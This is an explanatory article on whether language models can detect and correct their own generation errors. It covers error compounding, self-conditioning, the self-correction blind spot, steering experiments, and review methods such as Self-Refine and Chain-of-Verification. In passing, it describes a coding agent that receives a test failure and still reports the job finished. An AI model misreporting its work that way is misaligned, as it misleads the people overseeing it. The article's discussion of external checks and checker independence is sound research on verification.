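# Can language models correct errors that arise in their own generation?

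## What counts as correcting an error inside or outside the model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers reduce its mistakes by wording the instructions better, training it further, or giving it documents or the results of its own attempts. With all of these methods, the same model usually still writes the final text. Researchers have argued since at least 2023 over whether that model can correct its own errors or whether something outside it has to.

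Part of the disagreement is about words, because "correcting an error" can mean several operations and a check can be "outside the model" in more than one sense.

### How a model writes

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Microsoft's introduction for developers describes the writing as a loop. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. This loop, called generation, repeats until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The context is the text the model works from at any moment: the task, any documents or tool results, and its own output so far.

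In symbols, the probability of a text of n tokens is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Nothing in the formula marks a token as true or false. Once the software has appended a wrong token, that token is among the conditions for every later one, and the loop has no step that takes it back. A model can write "no, that was wrong" further on, but the mistake stays in the context beside the retraction unless some other program cuts it out. This is why, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, observe, an early slip can influence the whole remainder of a solution.

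People who disagree about self-correction often have different kinds of error in mind. A model can produce a wrong token in two ways. It may give the right token a probability of 95 percent, and the software may happen to draw another. Or the wrong token may itself be the most probable one because of the model's training. If the model runs again, the first kind of error will probably not recur, but the second probably will. Cai and colleagues distinguish these as stochastic and systematic errors, and they point out that further sampling can reduce stochastic error while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged.

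### Detecting, locating and repairing

Suppose the task is to add 48, 37, 26, 59 and 14, and the model keeps a running total:

- Line 1: 48 + 37 = 85
- Line 2: 85 + 26 = 101
- Line 3: 101 + 59 = 160
- Line 4: 160 + 14 = 174

The right answer is 184. Line 2 should give 111, and the lines below it are faultless additions to a wrong number.

Detecting the error means establishing that 174 is wrong. Adding the numbers in reverse order gives 184, and the mismatch shows that at least one of the two sums is wrong, but not which one or where the mistake is. Some checks, such as checking the last digit, would not reveal the error. The final digits 8, 7, 6, 9 and 4 add up to 34, so the correct total must end in 4, and 174 also ends in 4.

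Locating the error means tracing it to line 2. Lines 3 and 4 also show wrong totals, but only line 2 has a result that does not follow from what comes before it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use a similar criterion in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, where they ask the model for the first step whose claims cannot be justified by the problem and the earlier steps.

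Correcting the error means changing line 2 to 111 and redoing every line below it. Changing only line 2 leaves 174 on the last line.

There is some evidence that a model's abilities to detect, locate and repair its errors differ in practice. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured them separately on school arithmetic problems with three older models. GPT-3.5 classified 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27 percent when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent and repaired 29 percent, apparently because it sometimes solved the problem again correctly without identifying a mistake. Showing a model where its error might be helped only slightly in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). A model told only that its answer was wrong fixed 16.9 percent of its errors, and hints pointing to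 the suspect words raised this to 19.9 percent. It is therefore not possible to tell from a low correction rate alone which step failed.

### Where the evidence comes from, and who decides

Katanforoosh's Stanford lecture *Beyond the model* describes four methods that together cover most current practice in improving applications built on language models.

Prompting changes the instructions, such as by asking the model to work step by step or check its answer before finishing. Fine-tuning retrains a model on further examples or rewards, which alters its internal numbers and therefore the probabilities it computes. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and, according to IBM's *RAG vs. fine-tuning*, combines what it finds with the user's question in the prompt. In an agent loop, the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a calculator or a set of software tests. Ordinary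 code carries out the request and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Microsoft stresses that the model itself never executes anything.

All four are in-chain methods, meaning that what the generating model writes next determines the final output.

Two questions distinguish the methods from one another and from outside control: where the evidence of an error comes from, and who decides whether to accept the output. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), sorts methods partly by whether feedback comes from the model itself or from other models, tools, reference works or scoring metrics. The second question is prominent in Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). When someone prompts a model again to improve a plan, he asks who certifies the final answer, and whether the new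 prompt adds knowledge of the problem or merely urges another try.

The answers can differ for the same system. In the running total, a calculator may put 184 into the context and the model may still write 174. A small program can keep the wrong total from reaching the user by comparing the two numbers and withholding the answer when they differ. Such a program is an external control layer, a component outside the generating model that can reject, change or block its output regardless of what the model writes.

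| Method | Where the evidence of an error comes from | Who decides whether the output goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model's own review, plus anything the user adds to the prompt | The model |
| Fine-tuning | Outside sources (human ratings, answer keys, test results), during training only | The model |
| Retrieval | Outside documents | Usually the model |
| Agent loop | Outside tool results, error messages and tests | Usually the model |
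| External control layer | A test, rule, proof checker, second model or person | The outside component |

Fine-tuning fits awkwardly in the table because all of its evidence, though it may be excellent, comes before the model sees the current problem. For example, a model trained on a million graded sums gets no feedback on its answer to a new one.

The word "usually" is needed because engineers can build retrieval and agent loops either way. A coding agent may run the tests, receive a failure message and still report that the job is finished. If the code repository accepts only changes that pass those tests, the model has the same evidence but no longer decides whether its work is accepted. The correction loop that Samanta and colleagues built can also be set up either way. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time, and a verdict on the answer determines whether the loop stops. If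 the loop continues, the model identifies the first faulty step, and the surrounding software deletes that step and everything after it, then has the model continue from there. The verdict can come from the model or from an answer key. When the key is used, error detection and the decision to stop happen outside the model, but the model still locates and repairs the error.

### The strong thesis and the case against it

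Suppose training has made the wrong answer 101 a likely continuation of "85 + 26 =". The model uses the same weights to review its answer, and whatever made 101 likely may well make a favourable verdict on 101 likely too. Better instructions do not change those weights. A retrieved page or a tool result adds new information, but it affects the output only through more generation by the same model, which can misread or disregard it. This reasoning leads to the strong thesis that a correction method relying on the failing process inherits its failures, so only a check from outside can correct them. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) states the central claim that self-verification "inherits the blind spots that produced the error".

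Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known proponent of a view close to this one. He accepts that for many computational problems it is formally easier to check a solution than to find one, but he argues that this does not help a language model, because it retrieves likely-looking answers rather than working them out. He also cites two studies from his own laboratory in which self-verification made results worse, because the models passed bad solutions and found faults in good ones. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose using the model to generate candidate plans and external critics to decide which to accept.

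Yann LeCun (2024), formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told a Harvard audience that a language model's errors accumulate with every token and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reported that he said again in September 2025 that such models are "doomed". He objects to token-by-token generation itself, so an outside check would not answer his objection.

Kambhampati's evidence comes from models of the GPT-4 generation, and his view of language models as retrieval devices fits newer models poorly. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting an internal model's progress on 372 mathematical problems. His question about who certifies the answer still matters, because the company withdrew three of the papers for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

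Brilliant (2026) defends a more careful version of the thesis in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*. He argues that when a system judges its own work, errors in the answer and the verdict are correlated "by construction", because the same training data and biases shape both. But he makes his conclusion conditional on how strongly those errors are correlated in practice, and he says explicitly that not all self-evaluation fails.

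The opposing view rests on the observation that checking is often easier than producing. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave this as one of his reasons in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). In one of his examples, a paper for a large machine-learning conference takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77 percent of the time. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A model has to find a whole chain of coherent deductions to produce a proof, but it only has to judge whether each step holds to check one. A model might therefore recognise a correct answer that it could not reliably produce.

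Some measurements support this. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and human annotators' labels were the standard. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing the solutions. A model that approved every step would score the same as its share of right steps, so a higher score means that it rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

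Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Leike lists exceptions, such as that writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. He leaves open whether code is easier to check than to write when the reviewer is not allowed to run it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts a sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check, with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes as much work to check as to compute. By that standard, the running total is no easier to check than to compute, but repeating the calculation can still help. Adding the five numbers in reverse order avoids the step 85 + 26, so a second computation need not repeat the first one's error, even if the same model performs it.

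The two camps may also want different things. Kambhampati asks for a guarantee that an accepted plan is correct, while Leike asks for evaluation good enough to be useful, so a lower error rate would support his view. A model could halve its errors by rereading its work and still be unable to guarantee that any single answer is correct.

### External and independent

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, says that the maker and the checker must be separate. It recommends compilers and tests wherever they apply, and often a different model where they do not. Separation makes a check external, meaning outside the generating model, but does not make it independent. A check is independent when its mistakes do not tend to fall on the cases where the model is wrong.

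A checker can miss many more of a model's errors if it shares the model's weaknesses. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a checker misses 10% of errors in a general sample. The checker will miss about one of the 10 wrong answers if its misses are unrelated to the model's weaknesses, but all 10 if it can't detect exactly the kinds of errors the model makes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats independence as a property of a model and its checker together, which has to be measured. The measure is the rate at which the checker misses the model's own errors, divided by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the model and checker fail together. The ratio cannot be inferred from organisational structure, because two firms with separate staff, managers and budgets may license the same model.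 They would then meet the usual engineering standard for independent verification while sharing the model's blind spots.

A check can also be partly independent when the same model performs it. Brilliant recommends giving the answer to a new session of the same model that has not seen the reasoning behind it. He calls this "external", meaning external to the context. By the definition above, the check is internal because the model that generated the answer also judges it, though the check's errors may overlap less with the original ones.

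Even a reliable outside program may depend on the model for its inputs, so using one doesn't settle whether a correction counts as external. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* describes a validator for engineering designs that gave no wrong answers but still let bad designs pass, because it accepted a quantity from the model that it should have derived itself. The same can happen with the running total. A calculator that receives the five original numbers returns 184 and exposes the error, but if it receives only the model's last line, 160 + 14, it returns 174 and misses the error.

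## How an early error affects the rest of the generation

LeCun's objection that a language model's errors accumulate with every token comes down to a short calculation. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps do not affect one another, and one wrong step ruins the result. The probability of getting t steps right in a row is then pᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, however close p is to 1. Setting pᵗ equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task the model can complete with that probability:

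H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 90 percent of steps right has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 percent, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, on one of about 693.

One of LeCun's slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing token by token). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar assumptions but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

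Both readings assume that accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs an error. Suppose instead that a model goes wrong on 1 percent of steps but has a 20 percent chance, at every later step, of noticing and repairing the error. In the long run, it has no unrepaired error at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 percent, of its steps, whereas the formula predicts a decline to zero. But if one error makes the next more likely, the formula's prediction is too optimistic.

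### Accuracy falls when the context contains mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter English words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or know anything beyond the prompt, so any failure has to come from carrying out the steps.

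Open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were told to do the task without any working. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn would produce the same decline, but the models' accuracy was lower on later turns than on earlier ones. Because the scoring gave credit for a correct addition to a wrong total, this drop means the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

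A model's accuracy might fall over many turns because the context gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

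Larger models were no less prone to making mistakes after earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns when the history was correct, so size largely solved the problem of accuracy falling over long tasks. But their accuracy still dropped as the researchers added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which would explain why larger models do not lose it.

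A model's earlier answer can influence a later one even when the two answer different questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measured how the odds of its next answer changed. The paper traced the influence to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ten heads accounted for all of the influence in the smaller chat models, but the top ten accounted for only 28 to 40 percent in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Engineers may therefore be unable to remove the effect from a large model by switching off a small part of it.

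Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies on the running sum. Telling the model to recheck its previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used so many tokens that they ran out of context sooner and their performance collapsed. Qwen3 models made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Deleting old turns from the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B sustained the task for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent that has to remember its earlier actions cannot discard its history so freely.

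Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer, did best. With this "thinking" switched on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have weakened the models' tendency to produce a likely continuation of the text. Alternatively, the earlier errors may have had no effect because the software removes the reasoning from past turns and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

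Reasoning models could also take many more steps within a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, without writing out any reasoning, could add no more than six. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, which is low enough to allow very long tasks.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in annotated failures of agents on tasks more realistic than the running sum. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20 percent of cases on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). In a typical failure of this kind, the agent misjudged its progress and then repeated the same fruitless action. These figures are rough because the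 researchers worked from descriptions of failures and could not alter the history to see whether the failure went away.

### A wrong value can persist without any new mistakes

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated a simpler way for an error to last. The study gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. Each reply had to begin with a running count of the records, and all the replies stayed in the context. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

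Serval then changed one reply, at about step 100, to make its count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not returned to the true count 20 steps later. Each new count was correct given the one before it, as in the last two lines of the running total in the previous section. The model had also followed its instructions, which were to carry the previous value forward.

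A reminder of the true count before every message corrected all 20 runs within two steps. A single reminder was much less reliable. In a second experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record and gave the correct count once, after the first error. The irrelevant text caused counting errors in most runs. Of the 15 runs with an error, 5 never recovered, and 4 recovered for at least five steps and then went wrong again. No run went wrong when the reminder was repeated at every step.

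The reminder came from a program that counted the messages, so the result shows that the model will use a correct value it is given, but not that it can find one itself. A system with access to the true count could also write it into the ledger directly, without using the model.

### Wrong drafts affect reasoning models too

Although thinking removes self-conditioning, other kinds of error in the context can still lower a reasoning model's accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and programming, along with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each failed solution before writing a new one. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percent lower than when the models solved the same problems from scratch. On hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B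 fell from 52 to 18 percent when it was given one failed solution.

Stronger models' scores fell less. GPT-5's score barely changed on the 2024 questions but fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent on the 2025 questions. Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 4 points on any of the four competitions.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues investigated why using the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Software can compare the structure of different attempts, and the models' new attempts resembled the failed draft more closely than attempts made without it did. A model can therefore reject an answer and still repeat some of the steps that led to it.

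This result probably differs from Sinha's because a failed draft is harder to ignore than the earlier totals in a running sum. Those totals are just numbers, which a model can ignore and recompute, whereas the draft is a plausible approach to the same problem, and the prompt told the model to study it. Most of the models were reading drafts that other models had written, so the effect does not depend on the text being their own.

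A model that often solves a problem can still do badly on it when the context contains earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models 50 times on each of a set of spatial puzzles, with and without two earlier wrong answers in the context. For GPT-4.1, the success rate on a puzzle without the wrong answers was almost unrelated to the success rate with them (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean that the order of difficulty stayed the same). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

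### Models do recover from some errors

The compounding formula also assumes that errors are never repaired. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by taking step-by-step solutions that a model had got right, changing one step to a wrong one, deleting everything after it and having the model continue.

In 27.8 percent of cases the error led to a wrong answer. In 26.9 percent the model pointed out the mistake and fixed it. In the remaining 45.3 percent it reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, as it would if it wrote 85 + 26 = 101 and then 111 + 59 = 170 on the next line. Nearly three quarters of the errors therefore did not lead to a wrong answer, although many stayed in the text, where they could confuse a reader. The model may well recover less often on harder problems, because the test used only problems that it had already solved.

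A model's failure to repair an error is harder to explain when the model can recognise the error. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) described an early case. The researchers wrote questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false claim to support it. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The models had supported their earlier answers with mistakes they would not otherwise have made, which Zhang and colleagues called hallucination snowballing.

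More recent measurements on long factual answers fit this description. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed another unsupported claim than when it followed a supported one. The ratio of these risks rose from 1.28 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 2.85 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Part of this effect comes from topics the model knows nothing about, where every claim tends to be wrong. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71. The increase with size does not necessarily mean that larger models are less reliable, because the ratio also rises when errors after a supported claim become rarer.

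### The self-correction blind spot

Failure to correct an error is ambiguous. A model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by showing models the same error in two places. Chat software labels each stretch of text as the user's or the model's. Tsui put a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. He defined the blind spot as

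blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. A value of 0 means that the location makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own turn.

On school arithmetic problems with an inserted mistake, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2 percent of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 1.9 percent when it was in the model's own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training and three sets of problems, from trivial sums to competition mathematics. It was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run.

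Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. Accuracy rose from 18.3 to 79.6 percent on the school problems and from 20.0 to 50.4 percent on the competition problems. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to make many of these corrections.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in public collections of training examples. The typical example in ordinary collections contained none, because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models also had a small or negative blind spot.

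To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included errors and their corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent, even though almost none of the examples were mathematical and all the test problems were arithmetic, mathematics or similarly simple questions. Most of this change was real improvement, but the percentage slightly overstates it, because the blind spot also shrinks when accuracy falls on problems with the error in the user's turn. On the school problems, that accuracy fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, while accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent.

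Tsui also measured how the label changes activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in two small models. He recorded the activations at the last word of the error and took the average difference between the two placements. He then subtracted this difference from the activations while the model processed an error in its own turn, a technique called steering. Llama's accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9 percent to as high as 31.4 percent, which closes a little under half of the gap between the two placements. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely altered the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

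Tsui acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of turn structure. When the error is in the user's message, that turn is complete and the model begins a new response, but to correct an error in its own turn, the model must interrupt an answer it has already started.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in an agent's reasoning and asked the agent to audit its work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 settings, this significantly increased the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from never rejecting a wrong arithmetic step to rejecting it 87 percent of the time when it was repeated as a memory entry. Part of the gain came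 from setting the claim apart, since unlabeled brackets or tags also helped.

Rejecting the false step more often did not lead to more correct answers. Chen and colleagues found that the agents had often worked out the right answer silently and left the false step uncorrected. An explicit correction is still useful to someone who reads an agent's reasoning to check it.

### Most natural errors are not like the planted ones

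All the blind-spot figures above come from inserted errors, and Tsui states that 64.5 percent does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. He therefore ran a second test on errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them, it corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

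The samples are small, at 76 to 274 errors each, and some of the problems were at olympiad level. Without the olympiad problems, the correction rate on the mathematical set was 10.5 to 12.5 percent. By contrast, the 14 models corrected 88 percent of the errors planted in the user's turn on the school problems.

Unlike most planted errors, a natural error is one that the model itself made, often because its training had made the wrong answer likely. Moving the text to another speaker's turn does not change that training. Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model might fail to use its knowledge whether the error is in its own turn or another speaker's, so some of the remaining errors could also be correctable. But the experiment does not show that they are, and for small models like these, failure to use available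 knowledge has been demonstrated for only a minority of real mistakes.

The same difference may limit training on planted errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and fix them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks, because the models' own errors differed from the artificial ones. Sometimes a model flagged its mistake and then repeated it. Tsui measured his fine-tuning result on planted errors, so these findings do not contradict it, but they are a reason not to expect the same 76 percent reduction on natural errors.

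### A mathematical explanation that does not hold up

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose SPARC, a formal theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and describe how each generation step stretches or shrinks it. Multiplying these effects over all the steps gives a single operator. When this operator is applied repeatedly, each application eventually scales a disturbance by a factor of ρ, the operator's spectral radius. They claim to prove that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1.

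They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its effect on the internal state, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds

κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The two claims conflict. In the theory, the blind spot occurs when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there. They instead explain Tsui's result with "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, but by their first theorem there is no blind spot at that value. In their proof of the threshold, they also derive that the word's effect must be below κ* and then conclude that it must be above.

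The theory also misdescribes the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats an external error as fixed text and an internal one as a disturbance during generation. In Tsui's test, both errors are fixed text that he inserted, and they differ only in label and position.

Even with its reported measurements, SPARC does not support the idea that a blind spot follows mathematically from writing one token at a time. Petrova and Vejsiu report a blind spot of 64.5 percent for their four models, falling to 6.9 percent when "Wait" is added. But these are the averages that Tsui's study implies for 14 other models, and the four individual rates that Petrova and Vejsiu list elsewhere average about 36 percent.

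### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can sometimes break off and start again without being prompted. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used steering to push models off topic while they answered simple questions. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining probability while it was being steered towards human body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on.

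With steering, the model restarted in only 7.4 percent of its answers and improved by doing so in 3.8 percent. Four smaller models improved after a restart in fewer than 1 percent. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so the restarts were a response to it.

The off-topic text alone could be enough to make the model restart, without any special awareness of the steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings from answers in which the steered model had recovered and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its reply. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than under steering, and about 95 percent of those restarts succeeded. An error in the context is therefore also evidence that something has gone wrong, and a model can act on that evidence if the error is conspicuous. An answer about body positions to a question about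 probability is much more conspicuous than a wrong digit in a sum.

Good text in the context also has a lasting influence. When the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening, a judge scored the relevance of the text that followed at 30 out of 100, compared with 9 without the opening. Text that followed the model's own correction scored 55.

Instructing the model to get back on track after noticing a digression raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and the share that improved from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but each restart was no more likely to succeed. McKenzie and colleagues tried only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training.

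### Removing an error from the context

An experimenter can test whether the context makes an error persist by removing the error from it. If the model then gets the answer right, the earlier text was causing the error to persist. If the model makes the same mistake again, the cause is its training or the difficulty of the task. Self-conditioning and the miscounted ledger are examples of the first case. Most of the natural errors in Tsui's second test seem closer to the second case, since the models did not correct them even when the text was no longer presented as their own.

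A model can correct errors of the first kind in its own output. Without any change to its weights, the same model that continued the error can produce the right answer once the context changes, and in several of these experiments the change added no facts about the problem. The difficulty is deciding what to change. A sliding window deletes old text whether or not it is wrong, so it works only when the task does not need that text. Serval's reminder required a program that already had the right value.

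Adding "Wait" requires neither and needs the fewest resources of these interventions. But every problem in Tsui's benchmark contained an error, so his results show how much prompting a model to reconsider helps when it is wrong, but not the corruption rate, which is the share of right answers the prompt would turn into wrong ones.

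## Asking a model to review its own answer

Outside a benchmark like Tsui's, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the model is also asked to review answers that are right. Asking for a review raises accuracy only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it introduces.

Researchers proposed the best-known review procedures in 2022 and 2023. Reasoning models, which do much of their checking before they answer, came later. The procedures differ mainly in what the model's input includes during the check.

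### Critique and revision

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model with three prompts. The first asks for an answer. The second shows the model its answer and asks for criticism that identifies a specific phrase and a specific change to make. The third supplies the criticism and asks for a revised answer. The model alternates between criticism and revision up to four times, stopping early if its criticism indicates that nothing needs changing. All earlier drafts stay in the context. In one example, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one, criticised it as slow, and replaced the loop with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

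The gains depended heavily on the task. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones by 74.6 to 25.4 percent, but its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to the difficulty of detecting errors. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematical solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

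An unclear opening prompt explains one of the large gains from self-review. The model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44 to 67 percent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the opening prompt had not clearly asked for every word, whereas the review checked for missing ones. When they added the requirement to the opening prompt, the first draft covered 81.8 percent of the words, and the same review lowered this to 75.1 percent.

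### Check questions

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced open-ended criticism with specific questions of fact. In the main version of their method:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
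4. It revises the draft in the light of those answers.

A model asked to name politicians born in New York may list Hillary Clinton. If a separate prompt asks where she was born, the same model may answer Chicago, and it can then leave her off the final list. When Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, made such lists, only about 17 percent of the names were right, but it correctly answered about 70 percent of the separate questions about those names.

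Step 3 leaves out the draft because a model tends to repeat what is in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured the effect on short biographies, using software that checked each stated fact against retrieved documents. The documents supported 55.9 percent of the facts in the first drafts. This rose to 60.8 percent when the model answered its check questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7 percent when it answered them separately. Adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft raised the figure to 71.4 percent.

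Open questions like "Where was she born?" also worked better than yes-or-no questions like "Was she born in New York?", because models tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested.

These improvements came partly from listing fewer names. On the easier set of lists, the share of names that were right rose from 17 to 36 percent, but the average number of right names per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The procedure removed about three quarters of the wrong names and about a third of the right ones.

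Asking separate questions also can't reveal an error if the model repeats it in its answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that in engineering, a model may confirm its own wrong answer because it lacks specialised or recent information. In the biography experiment, a commercial system that searched for documents still did better on very rare facts.

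### Majority voting

Voting over several answers can improve accuracy without asking the model to review any of them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve the same problem 40 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems. Each attempt is generated separately, so an error in one cannot influence the others. A short program counts the votes without any information about the problem, so all the evidence for the chosen answer still comes from the model.

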